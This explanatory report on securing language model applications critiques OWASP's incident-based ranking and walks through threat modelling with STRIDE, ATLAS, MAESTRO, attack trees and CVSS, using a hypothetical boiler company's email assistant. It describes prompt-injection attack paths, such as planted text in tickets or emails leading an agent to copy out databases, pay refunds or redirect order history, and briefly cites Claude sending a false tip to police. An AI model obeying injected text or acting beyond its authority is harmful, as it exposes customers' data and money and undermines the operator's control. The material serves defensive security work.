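OWASP could not easily explain the small number of reported injection incidents by saying that defences against injection work better, because it tells developers to assume that attackers will fool the model. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. More plausibly, many injections succeed, but the software around the model limits the damage, so there is little to report. Yet the same limits should also prevent excessive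 agency incidents, and the records support that entry's high rank. Many of those incidents may have had no attacker, like the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, but OWASP would need to show this.

OWASP also takes the low incident count for prompt injection as a sign of good defences, and the high count for misinformation as a sign that practitioners underestimate the danger. Both interpretations could be true, but if a threat can deserve first place whether its count is high or low, the counts are a weak test of the vote.

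Even if the defence effect fully explains the gap, practitioners may be judging how dangerous injection would be to a poorly protected system, while the incident count covers only what gets past the defences companies already have. If the boiler company has just built its first assistant without such defences, the low count should not reassure it.

### What public databases miss

Another possibility is that most prompt injections never reach a public database. Security researchers have had this problem with SQL injection. In 2015 a news story used records from CVE, a public list of software flaws, to report that SQL injection flaws had surged to their highest level in three years. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) objected that CVE does not promise to cover every publicly disclosed flaw. A change in the number of records can therefore reflect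 a change in what people report or catalogue.

The gap is likely to be larger for prompt injection. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many organisations use. If someone hijacked the boiler company's own assistant, no outside manufacturer would need to file a record. The boiler company might not notice the attack, and would have little reason to publicise it if it did.

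The databases also count different things. EchoLeak, a flaw in a product with many customers, has one vulnerability record. It has no known victims, so it is a vulnerability rather than an incident. A database of harms, by contrast, might contain ten records for ten false answers from the same chatbot. OWASP calls all of its records incidents, but counting flaws and events together makes it hard to tell which threat does more damage.

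New European rules will improve only part of this evidence. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Constantin points out that the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. A flaw in the assistant's software could lead to a report, but the boiler company's decision to give the assistant too much access would not.

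### One event can fit several categories

OWASP's list includes both ways into a system, such as prompt injection, and possible results of an attack, such as the disclosure of sensitive information. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that sorts the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers and impacts. Amplifiers turn a small failure into a serious one. Excessive agency is among them, though it can also be a way in.

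NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese IT company's guide to the list, quotes an example from OWASP's entry on prompt injection. In it, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. An employee's model reads the text and uses the employee's access rights to copy out a database. This attack could reasonably count as prompt injection, excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure.

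Incident records will greatly undercount prompt injection if they give each event a single label based on its result. Suppose that 200 out of a hypothetical 1,000 recorded events begin with an injection. Of these, 120 end in a data leak, 60 end in some other harmful action, and 20 have no further result. Only those 20 would be labelled as prompt injection, so it would account for 2% of the records even though it caused 20% of the events.

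EchoLeak is a real example of this. Its public record lists it as a failure to make output safe, so a classifier could file it under improper output handling. OWASP also sometimes classifies an incident in more than one way. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up of incidents from early 2026 matched each one to two OWASP frameworks.

The classifiers can also make mistakes. If 400 of the 6,639 records described injections and the classifiers missed 40% of them, they would count only 240. That could change the ranking if other categories had similar counts. The 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort may matter too, because the detail missing from them could be how the attacker got in.

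### Why misinformation might rank so high

By contrast, practitioners rank misinformation near the bottom, but it ranks near the top in the incident records. This is the widest gap on the list. OWASP's explanation is that a false answer does more harm now that software acts on it.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by Mend.io, which sells software security tools, argues that security staff are used to looking for attackers and overlook failures that don't involve one. This seems likely, because a security team may not see a chatbot's wrong answer as its problem, especially if another department handles complaints about the chatbot.

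Mend.io goes further and says that the incident records show these failures to be the most expensive. But a count of records doesn't measure cost. One stolen customer database costs more than a hundred wrong opening times, but it counts as one record and they count as a hundred.

The category is also broad, since it includes incomplete and unsupported output as well as false statements. Models often make mistakes, so many events could qualify. Prompt injection, by comparison, requires a particular kind of input, and investigators may need the application's logs to prove it occurred.

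OWASP's choice of databases could widen this gap. A database of harms involving AI will include many false statements by models because these are often public, as when a court publishes a ruling about a lawyer who cited cases that a chatbot made up. Evidence of a hijacked email assistant usually stays in a company's private logs. If most of the misinformation records come from the harm database, their number partly reflects OWASP's decision to include that database.

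The false answers still happened, and a company whose agents act on a model's output should worry about them. But the high count is evidence that such failures are common, and weaker evidence that they deserve more of the security budget than prompt injection.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense effect | Attempted and successful injections at companies with strong and weak defences | Similar numbers of attempts, but many more successes where defences are weak |
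| Gaps in reporting | Private case files from firms that investigate incidents | Injection causes a larger share of cases than in public databases |
| Labels based on results | The same records with separate labels for cause and result | Many leaks and harmful actions turn out to begin with an injection |
| Choice of databases | A separate ranking for each database | Misinformation ranks near the top only in the harm database |
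| Classifier error | A sample of records that people have labelled by hand | The classifiers often miss injections, or label other failures as misinformation |

OWASP could carry out the last three tests with records it has already collected. But if prompt injection made up 3% of the records, a random hand-labelled sample of 300 would contain only about nine cases, too few to measure how many the classifiers miss. Reviewers would have to take extra records from the categories where missed injections are likely to end up, such as sensitive information disclosure, because checking only the records labelled as injections would not find the missed ones.

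More than one explanation could be true, and the records' focus on results probably explains much of the gap. EchoLeak's record and OWASP's support-ticket example both show how easily an injection can be recorded under another category. The effect of defenses is harder to test because the evidence is mainly failed attacks, which companies rarely publish.

A company can at least collect this evidence itself. If the boiler company logs 500 attempted injections in a year and no successes, its defences probably stopped some of them. If it logs three attempts, the absence of incidents may only mean that few people have tried.

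## How does an organisation build a threat model for a language model application?

OWASP's ranking covers language model applications in general, so the boiler company cannot learn from it which threats matter most to its own assistant. To find out, the company can build a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, by what paths, and which controls defend against those attacks.

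Most of the procedure is older than language models. A team lists what it wants to protect, draws how data moves through the system, marks the points where trust changes and lists what could go wrong there. It then works out how an attacker could combine these threats, scores the resulting paths, chooses controls, and repeats the work when the system changes. Moia and colleagues identify several design choices that affect the threat model, including where prompts come from, what resources the model can reach and whether it keeps learning after release.

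### What to protect, and from whom

The boiler company's assets include its customers' addresses and orders, the money the assistant can refund, and the inbox that customers rely on. Security teams traditionally set three goals for such assets: confidentiality (only the right people can read them), integrity (nobody changes them wrongly) and availability (they work when people need them). Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control. Agency control means the model cannot go beyond what its user intended or the organisation allows. An assistant that cancels an engineer's visit without being asked fails this goal even if nobody attacked it.

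The team also lists possible attackers by what they can access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds, from someone who can only send prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. The boiler company's most obvious attacker is someone who controls text the model will read, which includes anyone with an email account. A dishonest clerk is less likely but starts with more access. Changes to the system can also give attackers new ways to attack. If the company later trains its model on old emails, anyone who has written to it could have supplied poisoned training data.

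### Drawing the system and its trust boundaries

A data flow diagram shows where data comes from, where it goes and where it is stored. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists its four kinds of element as external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the boiler company's diagram, the customer is an external entity, and the model and the software around it are processes. The order database and the document store are data stores, and the arrows between all of these are data flows.

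The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that it trusts to different degrees. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts one where outside text enters the model's context and another where software acts on the model's output. Although the company chose the model and wrote its instructions, the survey treats it as an "untrusted code generator", so other software has to check the output before running anything.

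| Data flow in the boiler company's assistant | What changes at the boundary | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to the model | A stranger's text joins the company's instructions | Which account the email belongs to |
| Retrieved document to the model | Text of uncertain origin becomes evidence for an answer | Whether the document came from an approved source |
| Model's request to a tool | Generated text becomes an action | Whether the action is allowed, and any limit on its size |
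| Tool to the order database | The assistant's account reaches company records | Whether the order belongs to the sender |
| Reply to the customer | Data leaves the company | Whether the address matches the one on file |

These checks still apply when the agent has a valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, the assistant's password may give it access to the whole order database, but a customer's question about one boiler gives it no reason to read other customers' orders.

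### Listing threats with STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, an acronym for six classes of threat. The team goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could affect each element.

| Class | Meaning | Example in the boiler company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a customer's email address |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone plants a false warranty answer in the document store |
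| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | A clerk blames the assistant for a refund, and the logs don't show who approved it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Long emails use up the assistant's daily budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | An email makes the assistant use a tool that the sender could not use directly |

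Some classes need a wider meaning for language models. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation for generative AI, extends tampering to include contaminating training data and treats jailbreaking as elevation of privilege. For an assistant with tools, indirect prompt injection fits that class better than jailbreaking does, because it lets the attacker use someone else's permissions.

A single threat class can also cover separate problems. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, splits tampering in two because hostile data can enter where the software builds the prompt or where it runs tools and loads new skills. Different components control those two points, so a fix for one would leave the other open. The audit also lists the threats it excluded and explains why. This is good practice because colleagues otherwise can't tell whether the team dismissed a threat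 or never thought of it.

Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because one agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. A team can avoid some of this confusion by drawing the agent's parts separately, with its memory as a data store and each tool as a process. A more serious gap is that STRIDE assumes an attacker. None of its six questions would obviously have led a team to predict the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. At each boundary, the team should therefore also ask what would happen if the model made a mistake.

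### What ATLAS and MAESTRO add

STRIDE's classes are so general that a team new to language models may not know what to write under them. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can supply examples. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built it with Microsoft and others, and first released it in 2020 under another name, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. ATLAS lists attackers' aims at each stage of an attack, called tactics, and the methods that serve each aim, called techniques. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS.

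*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month and that one project helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Users can filter the techniques by maturity, which is useful because the evidence for them varies. CyberDefenders explains that either published research or a documented incident can support a technique, so an entry may describe an attack that has worked only in a laboratory.

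MAESTRO helps a team decide where to look. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides a system of agents into seven layers:

1. the foundation model
2. data operations, such as document stores and training data
3. the framework that developers use to build the agent
4. the servers and other infrastructure that run it
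5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance
7. the wider ecosystem of users, applications and other agents.

The team lists the threats in each layer, including those that involve no attacker, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal. It then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure to reach a running agent and plants false data in its data store. The false data then corrupts the model at its next update. A team that examined the infrastructure, the data store and the model separately could easily miss this attack.

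The layers work better as a checklist than as a precise classification. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) place tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 4 in another. They also argue that an agent's trust boundaries shift while it runs, because the model decides which tools to call. This makes it hard to predict which boundaries the agent will cross, but developers choose its tools, so a diagram can still show every boundary it might cross.

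None of these methods ranks threats by priority, and they can produce a lot of them. Leath and Huang's automated tool made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

### From separate threats to attack paths

To narrow down such a list, a team can start from what an attacker wants and work out which threats would help achieve it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant is a typical example rather than a copy of one hospital's system. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, software that plans tasks and runs tools. The orchestrator can consult patient records and outside services, such as a translator, before it sends a prompt to the model.

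Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) took the threat list in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* from earlier work on the same assistant. They had marked eight trust boundaries, applied STRIDE to each element and taken specific attacks from ATLAS, OWASP and conventional security. They treated data flows that cross a boundary as possible attack routes and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. This assumption keeps the list manageable but is risky for a language model, because hostile text can still do harm after it crosses a boundary, for instance if the orchestrator saves it in memory and uses it again.

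The two researchers gave the attacker three possible goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and stopping people from getting access to records. They drew an attack-defence tree for each one. The goal is at the top, the steps that lead to it are below, and each control is attached to the step it makes harder. A simplified tree for leaked records looks like this:

- Leak patient records, by doing both of the following in order:
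  - Control what reaches the model, in either of these ways:
    - misuse a valid account
    - intercept a user's connection
  - Inject a prompt that makes the model reveal records

An OR connector joins the two ways of controlling the prompt, because either is enough. An ordered AND connects that step to the injection, because the attacker must control the prompt before injecting anything. An ordinary AND also requires every step, but in any order. For example, an attacker can extract records from the model's training data only if the model has memorised them and the attacker can query it.

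A defender can attach tighter account permissions to the first way in, stronger encryption to the second, and filters to the injection. In other branches of the full tree, an attacker might take over another user's session and read what the assistant remembers from it, or receive a stored answer meant for someone else. They might also work out whether a particular patient's data was used in training, which can breach confidentiality even if the record itself stays hidden.

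### Scoring a path with CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored each step with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. One part of it, the exploitability score, measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
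| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person has to do something, such as click a link | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The values for privileges apply when the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout.

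The easiest attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs neither an account nor another person's help. Its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's account, PR falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to about 2.8. These numbers are not probabilities, so the drop does not mean the attack will succeed 27% less often.

A system that exists only as a design has no known flaws to score, so the researchers looked for published flaws that resembled each step and used their values. Where none matched, they adapted the values of a similar flaw. The arithmetic is exact, but the scores depend on judgements about which flaws are alike.

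They combined the scores by taking the highest for an OR, because an attacker will choose the easiest option, and the lowest for either kind of AND, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The full example has five ways to control the prompt, and the easiest, taking over a user's computer, scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too.

They counted the harm only once, at the goal. A serious loss of confidentiality adds 3.60, which brings the total to 7.49, and CVSS rounds this up to 7.5 out of 10. With this method, a step such as hijacking a session can appear in several trees with the same exploitability, while each goal has its own measure of harm.

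Another problem is the rule for rating the complexity of the injection. The researchers adjust this rating to match the complexity of most of the ways to control the prompt, and if there is a tie, they rate it high. They call this conservative, but high complexity lowers the score, which makes the system look safer.

In the simplified tree, the misused account has low complexity and scores 2.84, while the intercepted connection has high complexity and scores 2.22. With one way in of each complexity, the majority rule produces a tie, which makes the injection score 2.22, so the path also scores 2.22. If the hospital then makes interception impossible, the only remaining way in has low complexity, so the injection's score rises to 3.89 and the path's score to 2.84. Under the formula, the higher score means that the hospital is easier to attack, even though the attacker has fewer options. A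 team that borrows this method should drop the majority rule and score the injection separately for each way in.

### Which controls lowered the scores most

Nagaraja and Bahsi tested sets of controls on two paths an attacker could take to interfere with medical procedures. One was prompt injection, which also appears in the tree for leaked records. The other was orchestration error, in which an attacker manipulates the software that plans tasks. The researchers rated the cost of each control from 1, for a small change by one engineer, to 4, for a programme across the organisation.

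| Controls | Prompt injection: exploitability | Cost levels | Orchestration error: exploitability | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | – | 3.89 | – |
| On the main ways in | 2.84 | 3 | 2.84 | 2–4 |
| On every way in | 1.62 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 3–4 |
| On the attack step only | 2.22 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 2–4 |
| On both | 1.62 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, controls on every entry point reduced the attack path's score the most. These included stronger logins, sessions tied to a particular device, and narrower permissions for accounts and keys. Guardrails on the prompt itself achieved about three quarters of that reduction, and some cost less. Requiring a person to approve important actions had a cost level of 4 and did not lower the score further once the other controls were in place. For orchestration errors, controls on the attack step, such as a list of permitted tasks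 and checks on their order, gave the best value.

The cost levels show the range for the individual controls in a set, not the set's total cost. The set that covers every entry point for prompt injection has six separate controls, which a small organisation might find much harder to introduce than three guardrails.

The researchers also assumed the reductions rather than testing them. They decided that putting instructions and data in clearly marked fields would raise an attack's complexity from low to high. That may overstate the benefit, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label. CVSS has only two levels of complexity, so a filter that stops half of all injections could lower the score as much as one that stops nearly all of them.

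In the tree, an attacker also has to gain control of the user's prompt before an indirect injection. But someone who can edit an outside knowledge base may not need access to a user's account, and stronger logins would not stop them. The boiler company has a simpler version of the same problem, because its assistant reads email from anyone. In both cases, the score of 1.62 is a poor guide to the risk from indirect injection.

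Taking the lowest score along a path undervalues multiple defences. If two barriers each stop half of all attacks independently, only a quarter get past both, but this method gives two equally hard steps the same score as one. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because it discourages organisations from paying twice for the same reduction. That is reasonable when money is short, but human approval can still catch an attack that a filter has missed. They also leave logging and alerts out of the score because neither makes an individual attack harder, though they recognise that both can limit damage. An organisation that bought only defences that lowered its score would therefore have no record of what its assistant had done.

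### Can CVSS tell these attacks apart?

Critics had already questioned whether CVSS suits language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four scoring systems to 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. They found that the scores varied little between attacks, particularly for factors with a few fixed values, like those in CVSS. If a jailbreak and the theft of a model receive nearly the same score, it does little to help an organisation decide which to prevent first.

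Their method may account for some of the similarity, because averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle. They had three language models score the attacks, averaged the results, and then reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They tested the method on nine known software flaws and got scores close to the official ones, but those flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have seen the official scores in training.

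Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the criticism applies to attacks scored one at a time. They argue that CVSS becomes more informative when a team combines the attacks into paths, because the team can then see which step limits the attacker and how much a control would change the result.

Their results support only part of this reply. Of the 15 branches in their three trees, 13 have the same overall score of 7.5, including every branch of the tree for leaked records. They explain that they chose attacks that work over a network, assumed no existing defences, and assigned every goal the same level of harm. The formula also limits variation, since an attack over a network can have only ten different exploitability scores. They acknowledge that version 3.1 cannot properly represent problems such as an agent stuck in an expensive loop, and suggest that version 4.0 would suit these systems better.

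CVSS can therefore help a team compare controls on one path if the team checks the assumptions, but it is a poor way to decide which path matters most. To decide that, the team needs a measure of harm that fits its own work. In their other paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi multiply likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. An impact of 2 means minor effects on a few non-critical patients, while 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. These ratings also rely on judgement, but a doctor can understand and dispute them.

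### A design rule that needs no scores

A team can rule out some attack paths before it scores anything. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which EchoLeak exploited. An attack tree would join these three conditions with an AND, so removing any one of them blocks the path.

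People can easily create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and sometimes a single tool is enough. Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that could read strangers' public comments, access private projects and publish changes that revealed the contents of those projects.

In October 2025, Meta turned the warning into a rule for developers. *Agents Rule of Two* credits Willison and a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta's rule allows an agent to have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

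Meta's rule covers more than data theft. If an email tricks the boiler company's assistant into paying a refund, no private data has to leave the company, so the attack can work without meeting all three of Willison's conditions. It still meets all of Meta's conditions, because the refund system is sensitive and the payment changes something.

In April 2026, Gartner adopted a stricter version of the rule in its advice on reviewing uses of MCP. It told software leaders to treat any use that combines the same three factors as a "no-go zone" and, unlike Meta, made no exception for agents that a person supervises. Gartner's release does not mention Willison.

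Gartner's version would rule out the boiler company's assistant as first designed, since it reads strangers' emails, searches orders and sends replies. Meta suggests three ways to make a similar email assistant safer. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. The first two would make a customer service assistant nearly useless, and the third would usually require a clerk to check every reply.

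If the assistant can see only the sender's own orders and reply only to the address on file, it still has access to private data and a way to communicate externally, but both are limited. This design doesn't strictly satisfy the rule, but it leaves an attacker with much less to steal. The rule is more useful for identifying designs that need such restrictions than for deciding when the restrictions are sufficient.

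Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still be unsafe, because it might make mistakes or give false answers, and a user might approve a warning without reading it.

### Repeating the work after changes

A threat model describes a system as it was when the team drew up the model. Leath and Huang argue that threat models for agents go out of date quickly, because developers keep adding tools, changing prompts and connecting new data sources. Their own tool, TITO, scans an application's code and can compare the threats before and after each proposed change. In a demonstration on an agent with five tools, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds.

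Leath and Huang built the tool they describe, and they do not report how many threats it missed. The tool also concentrates on the first three of MAESTRO's layers, because those are the ones it can detect in code. It would not detect a supplier changing the model behind the assistant or an administrator giving the assistant's account wider access. The boiler company should review its threat model after changes like these too, and after any incident that the threat model did not cover.

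A small change can undo a control elsewhere. Suppose the company adds a tool that lets the assistant update customers' contact details. An attacker could forge a customer's email address, ask the assistant to replace the address on file, and then ask for the customer's order history. The assistant would still reply only to the address on file, but that address would now belong to the attacker. In the attack tree, this is a new ordered AND. The company could block this attack by having the software send a confirmation link to the old address before accepting a new one.

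## How many organisations assess these threats, and how well do the methods work?

In the international survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% in 2025. But a British government survey found that only 24% of businesses using or considering AI had security practices for it.

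There is much less evidence on whether threat modelling finds the right threats. In one 2026 trial, researchers applied three methods to a company's email and reporting system, and each method missed more than half of the relevant categories on OWASP's list.

### Why the surveys disagree

The Forum's 64% consists of the 40% of organisations that review their AI tools periodically and the 24% that assess them only once. A single assessment would miss a tool that the boiler company adds to its assistant six months after launch. The 40% is therefore a better guide to how many organisations could have an up-to-date threat model.

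The World Economic Forum wrote its report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026) describes who answered the survey. The British figure comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned with the Home Office.

| | World Economic Forum | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
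| Who answered | 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries | A random sample of 2,112 UK businesses |
| Whom the figure covers | Organisations in the survey | The 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or actively considering AI |
| What it measures | "Processes in place to assess AI security" | "Specific cyber security practices or processes" for the risks of using AI |
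| Result | 64% yes, about a third no | 24% yes, 38% not yet, 31% no plans |

Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. Among UK businesses with employees, about 97% have fewer than 50, so a representative sample mostly describes small firms. Executives and security leaders are more likely to work for large organisations. Large firms are also more likely to assess security risks in general. In the past year, 72% of large UK businesses had carried out a cyber risk assessment, compared with 30% of all businesses. Many small firms that have no process for AI risks have none for other risks either.

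DSIT's 24% also covers businesses that were only considering AI, which might reasonably have no security practices for it yet. This can explain only part of the gap. About 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools, and even if every business with security practices were among them, only about 35% of adopters would have such practices (24% of 31%, divided by 21%).

DSIT reports that the 38% were planning to introduce such practices within a year, but the answer they chose was "we may implement these in the next 12 months", according to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report. Some may only have meant that they hadn't ruled it out.

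The Forum did not survey a random sample, so a change in who answered could account for part of the rise from 37% to 64%. Its report also found that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 13% were using it without a process for assessing whether AI tools were secure.

Neither survey measures how many organisations build a threat model. A company could answer yes to DSIT just because it had told staff not to paste customer data into chatbots. DSIT also acknowledges that organisations may give flattering answers about their security, and the executives in the Forum's survey are at least as likely to do so.

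### Testing, monitoring and shutting down

TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by Check Point, a security vendor. In the survey, 56% of organisations either had no formal process for testing the security of their generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. Separating these two groups would be useful, because a skilled tester working ad hoc may find more flaws than a formal process that repeats the same few prompts. Only 17% had widely deployed controls that check inputs, outputs and tool use while an application runs.

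Monitoring seems to be more common. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) found that 65% of organisations monitored their agents but few did red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. NeuralTrust sells security for agents, and both vendors profit if readers conclude that they need more controls, so these figures are fairly weak evidence of how unprepared companies are.

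SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% used AI in red team work. This doesn't mean that 61% test AI systems, because a red team could use AI to write phishing emails and send them to a company that has no AI of its own.

The SANS Institute also asked 57 senior security leaders whether their priority had moved towards using AI for defence or towards protection from AI-enabled threats. 63% (about 36 people) chose defence and 16% (about nine) chose protection. The question left out attacks on a company's own AI systems, so a leader who had spent the year securing something like the boiler company's assistant would have had no suitable answer.

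The best recent data on incident response comes from ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates in AI audit, security and risk. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers workers in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in response to a security incident. According to an earlier ISACA release (2026), 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

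These are shares of people, not organisations, and an auditor may not know what the operations team could do in five minutes. The same problem affects ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, where only 12% of respondents reported a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly, and another 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed. Excluding those who didn't know raises the 12% to about 20%, which is still low.

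To switch off an assistant, someone at the boiler company has to know which account to disable, whether replies and refunds already in the queue will still go out, and who will answer customers in the meantime. If the assistant sends six replies a minute, an hour's delay means 360 more replies. The company could find out how long it needs by switching the assistant off on a quiet morning.

### What practitioners feared before chatbots

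Companies were poorly prepared for attacks on AI well before they began deploying language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though in some small ones the same person did both jobs. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, even though the group should have been better prepared than most, since ten were in cybersecurity and 18 had more than 1,000 employees.

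Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. That count comes from the paper's detailed results; its introduction gives 25 out of 28. One security analyst was much more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft, and none chose a supply chain attack. The researchers suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse.

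In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined whether attackers could get the access their attacks need. They surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic research.

| Attack | What most of the research assumed | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
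| Poisoning | The attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data | Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases |
| Copying a model by querying it | The attacker can send between 100 and 100,000 queries | 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit |

Researchers had therefore often studied attackers with more access than real ones were likely to have. But restricting access to the training data doesn't rule out poisoning. Some companies collected much of their data from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapted models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could have tampered with the model before it reached them. These risks make it more striking that nobody in the 2020 interviews chose the supply chain.

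Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their results mainly describe companies that build or train models. The boiler company can rent a model and never handle training data, but an attacker may need only one message to carry out a prompt injection, and may not need to see the model's output. Grosse and colleagues had asked for more research on attackers in that position, and EchoLeak later showed how much such an attacker might achieve.

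Security teams also have better reference material now. Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE's ATLAS provides one. Attitudes to suppliers seem to have changed less. In 2020, some organisations expected the providers of machine learning services to handle security for them. In DSIT's survey, 38% of UK businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software, because they bought from established companies. Only 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

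### Three methods on one company's system

A company that does build a threat model still has to choose a method. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They searched the academic literature in June 2025, found 337 papers and kept eight. Only four of the eight concerned generative AI, and only one, about older machine learning, had tested how usable its method was.

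The researchers tried the methods on software from a small or medium-sized company. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then writes market reports for them. It has 10 processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, but the researchers focused on four processes that use generative AI and the data going in and out of them. Like the boiler company's assistant, the system accepts text from outside and sends generated text back to customers.

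The AI-as-a-Service Framework divides a system into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds prompts and pre-trained models to the data flow diagram, then suggests threats from ATLAS and an OWASP catalogue.

The researchers compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten for language models. They excluded vector and embedding weaknesses as not applicable, which left nine categories.

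| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service Framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
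| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

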